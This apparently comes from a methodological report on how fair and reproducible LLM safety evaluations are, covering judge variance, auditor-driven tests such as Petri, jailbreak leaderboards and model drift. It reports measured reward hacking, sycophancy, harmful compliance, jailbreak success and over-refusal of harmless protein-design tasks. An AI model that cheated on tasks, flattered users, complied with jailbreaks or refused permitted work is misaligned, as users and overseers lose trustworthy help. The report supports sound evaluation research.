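Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, propose a standard form called a Judge Card. It lists the judge's version, the date of the check, the rule for reading its verdicts, and how often those verdicts change when testers rewrite the safety policy without changing its meaning. The researchers tested judges on records of AI agents at work, first running identical instructions several times to measure how often verdicts changed anyway. Beyond that baseline, moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed 9.1% of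 DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, and restructuring the policy's sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge, showed no changes beyond the baseline.

How testers count unreadable verdicts can greatly affect the results. Gemini 3 Flash often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read. Its overall rate of extra changes was 7.6% when Weng and colleagues left these out and 26.6% when they counted each as a change. The card also gives a single overall score, but the researchers chose its weights, and the ranking of the judges depended on the policy. Testers should fill in the card for the policy they use, and readers will learn more from the separate entries than from the total. Even with the card, testers can repeat the grading only while the judge model is still available.

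### When the disagreement is about values

All of this assumes there is a true rate to measure, but Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that harm has no universal definition. A question about drugs may concern something illegal in one country and legal in another, and developers set different rules for their models. Two judges that disagree about a reply to such a question may both be applying their own standards correctly.

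Weng and colleagues tested how much the standard matters by giving judges a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and nearly all went from unsafe to safe. By their own figures, changing the standard had several times the effect of rewording that kept the meaning the same, although they describe the two effects as about equal. Much of the disagreement between tests may therefore come from people wanting different things from a model, which improving the judge will not resolve.

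Differences in values don't explain every disagreement, however. Zhang's twelve versions shared one definition of harm and still gave different rates. Differences in values may partly explain the copyright results, since a definition based on actionable information leaves it unclear whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. But they don't explain why a judge with a fixed standard would make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

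Beyer and colleagues would limit tests to requests that most developers consider harmful. This makes comparisons fairer but leaves out contested subjects, which a buyer or regulator may particularly want to compare models on. Testers can keep those subjects if they state their definition of harmful and grade the stored replies under both a strict and a lenient definition, which requires no further queries to the target models. If model A has the lower failure rate under both, people who disagree about what counts as harmful can still agree that A did better. If the order changes, anyone claiming that one model is safer has to say which definition they used.

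## Tests that write new prompts for each model

The case for shared prompts applies to *fixed-prompt tests*, which send every model the same prewritten prompts. In an *adaptive test*, each prompt after the first depends on how the target model responded to the previous one. Two models that start with the same message may receive different ones by the third turn, so the gap between their scores could reflect the prompts as well as the models.

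Defenders of adaptive tests argue that every model goes through the same procedure. In an oral exam, every candidate gets the same examiner, topics and 20 minutes, but the follow-up questions depend on the candidate's answers. Most people would call that fair as long as the examiner is equally good at finding the gaps in every candidate's knowledge. Researchers can measure whether an automated examiner is equally good with every model, and a few have started to.

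### How Petri runs a test

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool of the same name that runs adaptive tests automatically. A researcher starts by writing a *seed instruction*, a short plain-English description of a scenario and of what the researcher wants to learn. The seed usually doesn't script the conversation. In one seed, a wealth management firm asks an AI adviser for portfolio recommendations, and the client files show that tomorrow the firm will update the adviser to favour high-risk investments for everyone.

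A model called the *auditor* turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target model's system prompt, plays the user, and invents the tools and their outputs, such as the contents of a file the target opens. After each reply, the auditor chooses what to send next. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.

A judge model then reads the transcript. It first picks out the relevant passages, which makes it less likely to invent details, and then scores the target on dimensions such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. The original version had 36 dimensions.

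Rollbacks make it harder to compare targets fairly, because targets tested under the same settings can get different numbers of attempts. A target that refuses early may face several new approaches, while one that complies immediately faces only the first.

Anthropic needed a lot of trial and error to get the auditor to work as intended. Early versions stopped after one refusal, or kept pressing the target until it did things that matter only when a model does them unprompted. In scenarios meant to test whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the auditor sometimes asked leading questions, so the test measured whether the model followed instructions instead. An auditor that did this more often with one target than with another would distort the comparison, even with the same seed.

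### Scores for comparison only

In the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Five models each served as both auditor and judge. Each tested model had 555 conversations (111 seeds with five auditors) and 2,775 scores (five judges for each conversation). Those scores are far from independent, since they all come from the same 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most dimensions.

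Two of the 14 models, gpt-oss-120B and Kimi K2, often formatted tool calls incorrectly when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service. Such errors could make a model look safer than it is, because they prevent it from using its tools at all, including in harmful ways.

Anthropic describes the pilot as an illustration and "not a definitive benchmark". It also warns that the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the seeds aren't designed to bring out the behaviour a given score measures. For example, if 10 of the 111 seeds give a model a chance to deceive, and it scores 0.5 on those and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.045. If the tester adds 70 seeds that offer no such chance, the average falls to 0.028, though the model hasn't changed. A second model that scores 0.25 on the same ten seeds drops from 0.023 to 0.014. The first model still scores twice as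 high, so the relative scores are more informative.

That argument works when the extra seeds are irrelevant to the behaviour. Seeds that elicit the behaviour can change how the models rank, just as a different mix of direct and indirect requests can.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Two models served as auditors and three as judges, so each target had 362 conversations and 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Anthropic ran its own models and OpenAI's without step-by-step reasoning by default, to get a wider range of behaviour, so the settings were not quite uniform across targets.

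The January version also tried to make the scenarios more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic revised the old seeds and added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back implausible ones to be rewritten. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in signs that Claude models had noticed the test. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took less unrequested initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was probably because the tempting opportunities now came later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some models missed them. Part of the apparent improvement therefore came from the new scenarios.

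Petri has since moved to Meridian Labs, which develops it with the UK AI Security Institute. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, by default the auditor gets up to 30 turns and can roll back, and the realism filter is off. Two teams that both report "Petri results" may therefore have used different procedures. For measuring a single behaviour reproducibly, Meridian Labs suggests a companion tool, Petri Bloom, which generates a set of tests for that behaviour.

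### Does the auditor's influence cancel?

The earlier breakdown of a failure rate by wording also works for auditors:

$$\text{failure rate} = \text{average} + \text{model} + \text{auditor} + (\text{model} \times \text{auditor})$$

If one auditor is tougher than another by the same amount on every model, using the same auditor for both models keeps that difference out of the gap between their results. But an auditor may also be better at probing one model than the other, and this still affects the gap.

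Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, tried to measure how much of a score comes from the auditor. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is for organisations that have to choose between models in a language or sector with no safety benchmark. As in Petri, an auditor conducts a conversation from a scenario and a judge grades it. The judge gives each of $N$ scenarios a mark $s_i$ from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the score is the average on a scale of 0 to 100:

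$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The researchers had no correct answers to check the tool against, so they tested whether it could detect a known difference. They took models of three sizes and compared each with a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. They calculated the chance that a random run of the original would outscore a random run of the altered copy, where 50% would be no better than guessing. With the two larger local models as auditor and judge, that chance was between 89% and 100%. This was a fairly easy test, because two commercial models that both refuse most harmful requests differ much less than these pairs did.

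They also estimated how much the target, the auditor and the judge each contributed to the variation in scores. Their measure, *partial eta squared*, compares the variation due to one factor with that same variation plus whatever none of the factors explains:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{unexplained}}}$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared differences. The fraction was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These add up to more than 1 because each fraction leaves out the other two factors. The target mattered most, but the auditor and judge also mattered a good deal. Results were similar for the safe models alone, so the contrast with the altered copies doesn't explain why the target mattered most.

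The third check was how stable the score is across runs. For the safe models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs. Dividing 8.3 by the square root of 10 gives an estimate of 2.6 points for the typical error in a ten-run average, or slightly more after a correction for the small sample. A 5-point gap between two models on this eight-scenario test could therefore easily be chance. Gautam and colleagues conclude that ten runs settle the score to within about a point, because an average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points away from the average of ten. That is too optimistic, because the nine runs came from the same ten. Leaving out one run of ten always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, and 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.9.

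The most important result for fairness came when Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5, which is much stronger than the local models, as auditor and judge. The auditor's contribution rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to 0.18. They argue that much of the judge's influence cancels out in the difference between two models' scores, because reliable judges mostly disagree about how high to score every model. They didn't measure how much of it cancels out. The auditor's influence doesn't cancel in the same way. GPT-5 pushed even the safe models' scores towards the bottom of the scale, and the gaps between them collapsed.

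In an invented example, models A and B score 70 and 50. A judge who is 10 points stricter gives them 60 and 40, so the gap is still 20. A very strong auditor, however, might lower the scores to 8 and 5. A is still ahead, but a 3-point gap is hard to tell from noise. A weak auditor might raise the scores to 97 and 95, which causes the same problem.

Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the models it tests. This helps when the models are similar, but it is hard to apply when comparing a small model with a large one, since an auditor that suits the small model may be too weak for the large one.

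Petri went through the same three checks. At least one of its 38 current dimensions, a general rating of "concerning" behaviour, passed all of them. But only about a third of the dimensions distinguished between the models, and some of those measured ability or amount of activity instead of safety. Someone using Petri to rank models should choose the dimensions beforehand, because picking from 38 afterwards makes it too easy to find one that favours a preferred model.

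### A Norwegian procurement exercise

Gautam and colleagues illustrated the resulting evidence by comparing two families of open models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, as a Norwegian public agency might. They used 36 scenarios, five turns per conversation and ten runs. The table shows Borealis's results minus Gemma's, in percentage points. Positive differences in score and negative differences in severe failures favour Borealis.

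| Parameters | Gap in score | Gap in share of most severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | +7.0 | −4.7 |
| 27 billion | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better at every size, although the 0.8-point gap is within the variation between runs. Its lead varied by category. At 4 billion parameters, it led by 24.0 points in healthcare, 15.2 in public-sector scenarios and 10.6 in safety. In the language category, Borealis and Gemma scored about the same, but Borealis had more of the most severe failures at three of the four sizes, by 2.5 to 3.8 points. These differences are small, so the language results are closer to a tie than to a win for Gemma. Still, an agency mainly concerned with severe failures in that category would have no reason to follow the overall ranking.

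The largest Borealis won but was not very safe. It scored 43.7 out of 100 and received the worst possible mark in 15.3% of scenarios. Gautam and colleagues call the exercise a sensitivity analysis and don't recommend either model based on it. Changing the auditor or the scenarios would make it a different test.

### What the auditor knows

An auditor's influence also depends on what the tester gives it to read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (October 2026) had Petri auditors test coding agents for three behaviours. The first was *reward hacking*, which here means cheating on a programming task that has no honest solution. The second was *sycophancy*, or giving in when a user insists on a bad change to the code. The third was complying with harmful instructions that appear among harmless tasks.

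Some auditors got only a description of the behaviour and the setting. Others also got an open-source codebase as inspiration for realistic scenarios, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. Each figure in the table is the average score for about 20 conversations. A panel of three judges scored the conversations from 1 to 10, where higher is worse.

| Behaviour | Auditor | Target | Description only | With codebase | With transcripts |
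|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
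| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Grok 4.5's reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, could read transcripts. The obvious explanation is that the auditor learned Grok's weaknesses from its record. That could make comparisons unfair, because an auditor might learn more about one target than about another.

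Slater and colleagues tested this explanation, and it mostly failed. The auditors with transcripts had also received the abstract of the source benchmark, which measures how often models cheat on impossible tasks. When the researchers supplied the abstract without transcripts, most of the increase remained. The auditors seem mainly to have gained a clearer idea of what to look for. In a further experiment with five seeds from another team, which described reward hacking in different terms, the same judges found no effect from the transcripts.

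The codebase had the opposite effect, lowering the reward-hacking scores in both pairs where they had room to fall. A similar resource also lowered them in three of four pairs with the other team's seeds. Slater and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data can't distinguish. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, which would make the lower score an artefact. Or the target may cheat less when a task looks like real work, in which case the lower score is the more accurate one.

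For comparisons between models, the sycophancy rows are more troubling than the jump to 6.1. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 2.4 points worse than Grok 4.5. When the auditor had the same codebase for both targets, DeepSeek scored 0.9 points better. That lead could be due to chance, but the gap shifted by about 3.3 points, roughly three standard errors by the published intervals. This was the most striking of several such shifts, so chance may have exaggerated it. With Grok as auditor, DeepSeek scored clearly worse in all three conditions.

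The same change to the procedure therefore moved the two targets' results in opposite directions, which is the effect that the last term of the formula describes. The experiment used only two auditors and two targets, all on coding tasks, so it can't show how common this is.

Safeguards may also block an auditor from running a test. OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol when it tried to test harmful compliance, though not when it had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to leave that auditor out of the analysis for this behaviour. A tester who counts such a blocked conversation as a pass wrongly credits the target for safeguards that acted on the auditor.

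### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ranks models with a fixed-prompt test, although it seems to involve an expert hunting for each model's weaknesses. The researchers tested four leading models on harmful requests in five areas: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. They counted an attack as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one area.

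The testers ran 1,500 attacks built from a catalogue of 67 components. A program put together 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester specified the other 500 by hand. The report calls these 500 attacks "expert-guided".

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
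| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Every model got the same 500 expert-guided attacks, and Timm and colleagues state that they didn't optimise the set for any model or area. If the expert had worked on each model in turn, the counts would partly measure how well that person understood each one. The expert chose components that had worked well in the past and spread the attacks evenly over 23 main types.

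Past experience could still bias the test if the expert had practised more on some models than on others. The random attacks provide a check because they didn't depend on the expert's judgement, and they produced the same ranking of the models. Across the ten combinations of area and model for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more forcefully.

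FAR.AI tested the models under nearly identical conditions, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls them identical. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning level and the other two at a high one, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to attack. Gemini's replies also had a much lower length limit, though this cut off fewer than 0.1% of them. Both differences would tend to help the models that did worse, so they can't explain the ranking.

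The judge is a bigger source of uncertainty. When people checked 600 replies, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. With those error rates, an attack that truly worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and just miss the 75% bar. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had no universal jailbreaks in biology, and the judge may be part of the reason. (It can't have missed equally often on every attack, since the older Grok 4.3 had ten.)

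Timm and colleagues say that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. They have good evidence of this for Gemini and Grok, since the miss rates were similar, at 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. But the check covered older versions of Claude and GPT, and after a second review it contained no successful attacks on either, so their miss rates are unknown. Still, the judge would have to miss a very large number of successes on Claude and GPT to account for counts of 0 against 231. The split between the two stronger and the two weaker models is therefore much more certain than the exact counts.

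### What zero out of 1,500 can show

The earlier calculation for a run of refusals also gives a 95% upper limit on $p$, the share of all possible combinations that are universal jailbreaks. For the 1,000 random attacks it is

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%$$

That strongly suggests such attacks are rare in this catalogue, but it is only weak evidence that none exist. The catalogue allows more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would still mean more than 300,000 such attacks.

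The 500 expert attacks aren't a random sample of any population, so they can't be used to calculate a percentage limit. Putting all 1,500 attacks into the formula would therefore give an unjustified limit of 0.2%. The expert attacks were a harder test, which the two models also passed.

The $14,000 figure depends on the same kind of upper limit. It is an estimated lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this kind of search, if one exists. Someone with a better method might pay far less. Timm and colleagues give the same lower limit for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found no universal jailbreak. The number reflects the size of the search and can't be used to distinguish Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

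A model with zero universal jailbreaks may still give harmful replies, since an attack that worked on 40% of the requests in an area would not count as universal. The first round tested each attack on only eight requests per area, and an attack had to succeed on at least four to advance. That screen was reasonable, because an attack with a long-run success rate of 75% would pass it 97% of the time.

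### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 came fifth and sixth, both at 4.1%. The news site iAfrica reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

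A gap between 4% and 50% is hard to explain by the choice of scenarios. But the gap between first and fifth place could come from a single scenario, because a model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. Rerunning the same 25 many times wouldn't show whether the ranking holds in other scenarios.

Developers rank differently depending on the hazard. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google did best on prompt injection and badly on reward hacking, but with different models, so this doesn't show that any one model resists the first and is prone to the second.

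"Within 15 attacks" states how many attempts were allowed, but a reader would also need to know whether all the models faced the same 15. If Gray Swan wrote new attacks for each model, the results would also reflect how well it wrote them, although that alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2.3% to 94.3%.

### Is an equal procedure enough?

People who want something harmful from a model respond to a refusal by changing their prompt and trying again, so a test that does the same comes closer to what a model will face. Timm and colleagues left such methods out because of their cost, but acknowledge that they can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave accordingly presents the result as a minimum that any model should meet. The omission also matters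 for the ranking, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at zero and the excluded methods are the most likely to break the tie.

Adaptive tests are also better suited to long conversations. If a scripted test sends "Now do the same for the second file" to a model that has just asked which file to open, the rest of the exchange makes no sense. An auditor can answer the model's question and continue the test.

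However, the auditor may be better at probing one model than another. Suppose models A and B would each misbehave in 20% of scenarios if probed well, but the auditor finds the right approach in half of those scenarios with A and a quarter with B. The measured misbehavior rates would be 10% for A and 5% for B, making B look twice as safe.

Whether that is unfair depends on the claim. The scores support the claim that B holds up better against this auditor with this budget, because being hard to probe protects a model against an attacker with the same skills. They don't show that B is less inclined to misbehave, since a different auditor might find B's weak points more easily than A's. Many of Petri's dimensions, such as deceiving the user unprompted, are about inclination, and for those an equal procedure is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison. A fixed-prompt test avoids unequal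 probing, but it supports claims only about prompts like the ones on its list.

Testers can check for unequal probing by using auditors from several companies on the same seeds. If model A does worse with all of them, one auditor's skills are unlikely to explain the gap. Testers should publish the result for each auditor, because an average over five auditors would hide a disagreement like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 on sycophancy.

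For attacks that don't depend on a long exchange, testers can also swap the prompts, sending those that worked on model A to model B and vice versa. Each model is then tested only on prompts that worked on the other, so neither is at a disadvantage from facing prompts selected because they worked on it. If the prompts that worked on A also work on B 60% of the time, but those that worked on B work on A only 10% of the time, A is probably more robust. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found this kind of asymmetry in a competition that Gray Swan ran for human attackers. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A fixed list of attacks that worked on weak models may therefore reveal little about how strong ones would fail.

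## When the model or the test changes between measurements

A claim that a model is safer than its predecessor usually rests on scores taken months apart, and the product or the test may have changed in between. A *moving target* is a comparison over time in which the model, product, prompt set or judge has changed as well as the score.

A model can change while its name stays the same, because some names are *aliases* that the provider can point at a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined how providers disclose such changes and found that DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Someone who tested deepseek-chat at the start and end of that period would have tested two different models.

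A company can change a chatbot without changing the model itself, for example by rewriting the system prompt, adding a filter, or sending sensitive conversations to a different model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) suggests how much this could matter. The researchers ran long conversations between ChatGPT-4o and another model playing a user drawn to delusional ideas. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the programming interface, although OpenAI presents the two as the same or nearly the same model.

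Test builders also replace prompts, as Anthropic did when it revised Petri's scenarios, and they replace judges. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used newer models to regrade the replies in a mental-health benchmark whose original judges were no longer available. GPT-4.1 gave consistently lower marks than GPT-4 Turbo had given the same replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the older Gemini Pro. The marks for empathy and active listening fell most, and those for safety fell less.

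### From 19.8 points to 7.57

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark measures the *resilience gap*, which is the share of unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts minus the share when the same requests are made in plain words. Version 0.5, from October 2025, reported a gap of 19.8 points for text systems. Version 1.0, from October 2026, reported unsafe replies to 18.65% of the jailbreak prompts and 11.08% of the plain ones, a gap of 7.57 points.

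*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* says that the drop over a year isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

The choice of models alone could explain most of the drop. Version 1.0 tested eight open models. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged slightly below zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. MLCommons doesn't yet know why. Those models may be robust, they may not have understood the disguised requests, or the judge may not have understood their replies.

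MLCommons selected ten models but lost two when the company hosting them changed its catalogue. If both had been small models with the same average gap as the other three small models, the headline figure would have been about 10 points.

The choice of requests also affects the gap, which depends partly on how often models reply unsafely without an attack. For version 1.0, MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models, which excluded those that every model refused. It then favoured requests that most of the models handled safely. If the requests had drawn unsafe replies only 2% of the time without an attack, the same result under attack would have produced a gap of nearly 17 points.

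A change of judge can also shrink the gap, because grading errors pull two scores closer together even when the judge makes them equally often on both. MLCommons published its judge's error rates, but they can't be used to correct the scores. On a set of replies graded by people, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held for the whole benchmark, the judge would have flagged more than 37.9% of all replies, since it flags unsafe replies more often than safe ones. The actual total was 18.65%, so the graded replies were probably much harder to judge than the rest.

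### Separating the causes

Suppose the old model scored 20% on the old test, and the new model scores 8% on the new test. The failure rate has fallen by 12 points. To find out how much of that is due to the model, the tester runs the old model on the new test, and it scores 12%. The calculation is then

$$20 - 8 = (20 - 12) + (12 - 8) = 8 + 4$$

The old model's score fell by 8 points when only the test changed, so only 4 of the 12 points come from the model.

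If the old model is no longer available, the tester has its 20% on the old test and the new model's 8% on the new test, but can't obtain the old model's 12% on the new test. Without that score, the tester can't tell whether the new model accounts for all of the improvement or none of it. The new model might even be worse, since the old model could have scored 6% on the new test.

If the old test is still available, the tester can instead run the new model on it, provided the old prompts haven't ended up in that model's training data. If the new model scores 15%, the change of model accounts for 5 points of the difference and the change of test for 7. The two methods may give different splits, because the new model's advantage may be larger on one set of prompts than on the other.

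The result has a margin of error. With 264 requests, the number in version 1.0, the 95% interval for a fall from 12% to 8% runs from a rise of about 1 percentage point to a fall of about 9, if the results are not paired by request.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

In mid-2023 many users felt that ChatGPT had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this by comparing the March and June *snapshots* of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider promises not to change. The table gives some results from the revised paper, in percent.

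| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Gives code that works exactly as delivered | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| Gives code that works once extra text is removed | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Directly answers a sensitive question | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Does so when the question comes in a jailbreak | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

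The original paper's first test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, added 500 numbers that weren't prime. Based on the combined results, GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. Because the original test contained only primes, these guesses produced a high score in March and a low one in June.

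Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-primes of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two teams had chosen their non-primes differently. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, which left only the hardest to recognise, about 5% of the non-primes in that range. Chen and colleagues drew from all of them, so most of theirs had a small factor, and the March version could evidently spot many of those.

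The reply's main argument is that changed behaviour isn't the same as lost ability. A model gains most of its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training. Companies then adjust its behaviour more cheaply and more often. A model can keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

The revised results fit this well. The prompts included an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4 followed it in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but not in June, when its answers were about four characters long. Without the instruction, its accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller drop than with it. GPT-4's code had improved, but the model had started adding formatting marks that stopped the code from running.

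Still, anyone whose software depended on those prompts got worse results, even if the model could have done better with different prompts. Zou told Scientific American, for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for safety scores, which measure behaviour. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June, so it had become more cautious with those questions, even if it knew as much as before. A test with fixed prompts can't establish whether it had also become more cautious when the same requests were worded differently. GPT-3.5 went from 2 direct answers to 8, a rise of only about two standard errors.

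Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to see how much its answers varied by chance, a check that many later studies lack. On an opinion survey, 27% of answers changed between the March and June versions, while 2.8% changed between the two runs of the March version and 7.0% between the two runs of the June version. Chance therefore can't explain most of the change.

### What later studies found

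Later studies have found that safety behaviour changes greatly between some model versions and barely at all between others. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. Google changed the available Gemini versions twice while the researchers were designing the test. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade people towards physical violence or sexual assault of minors about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier versions.

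Weidener and colleagues also gave each of their protein-design tasks five times to three versions of Claude Opus. Based on the majority of the five replies, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same tasks. Version 4.7 refused those tasks and 23 more, 21 of them harmless. The researchers describe this as stricter refusal with no gain in catching harmful requests. A filter caused most of the Claude refusals in their follow-up test, so the change may have been in the product rather than the model.

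A newer version of a model may refuse more or less often than the one before it. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more often.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares its own results from October 2025 with those that another benchmark, SpiralBench, collected in August, using the 14 opening prompts the two share. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive when tested through the API. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in set-up caused the reversal.

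This result is a good reason to avoid aliases in safety tests, but a weaker reason to give up on the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the model name the researchers tested was an alias. Their sample of fourteen prompts was also small, and the two earlier Claude Opus versions show that even a new release can leave refusals unchanged. The researchers go too far in concluding that safety benchmarking is practically useless if a model can change this much under the same name.

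### Retired models, failed reproductions and replaced judges

The best counts of retired models come from medicine. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for the 50 most used language models and found 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years afterwards. In 256 cases, the model was already retired when the paper came out. The 41.6% figure could rise, because GPT-4o, one of the most cited models, had no retirement date yet.

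In software engineering research, incomplete code and data have been a bigger obstacle to reproduction than missing models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started with 85 papers from two 2024 conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and seemed to come with the necessary code and data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and fully reproduced none. Model changes may explain some of these five failures, but not the 13 studies whose code and data were too incomplete to run.

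Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight open models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt. Within ten weeks the hosting service had withdrawn four of them, so nobody could rerun the study as designed.

A replacement model can also give misleading results when it appears to work. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) asked audio models how old a speaker was. In May 2026, partway through data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o Audio Preview with gpt-audio. On the same recordings, refusals to say whether the speaker was over 13 rose from 94.0% to 100%, so the new model looks slightly more cautious if only refusals are counted. But when the researchers asked directly for an age, about a third of gpt-audio's replies asked for the recording, which it had already been sent. None of its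 replies described anything in the audio, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the sound had reached the model.

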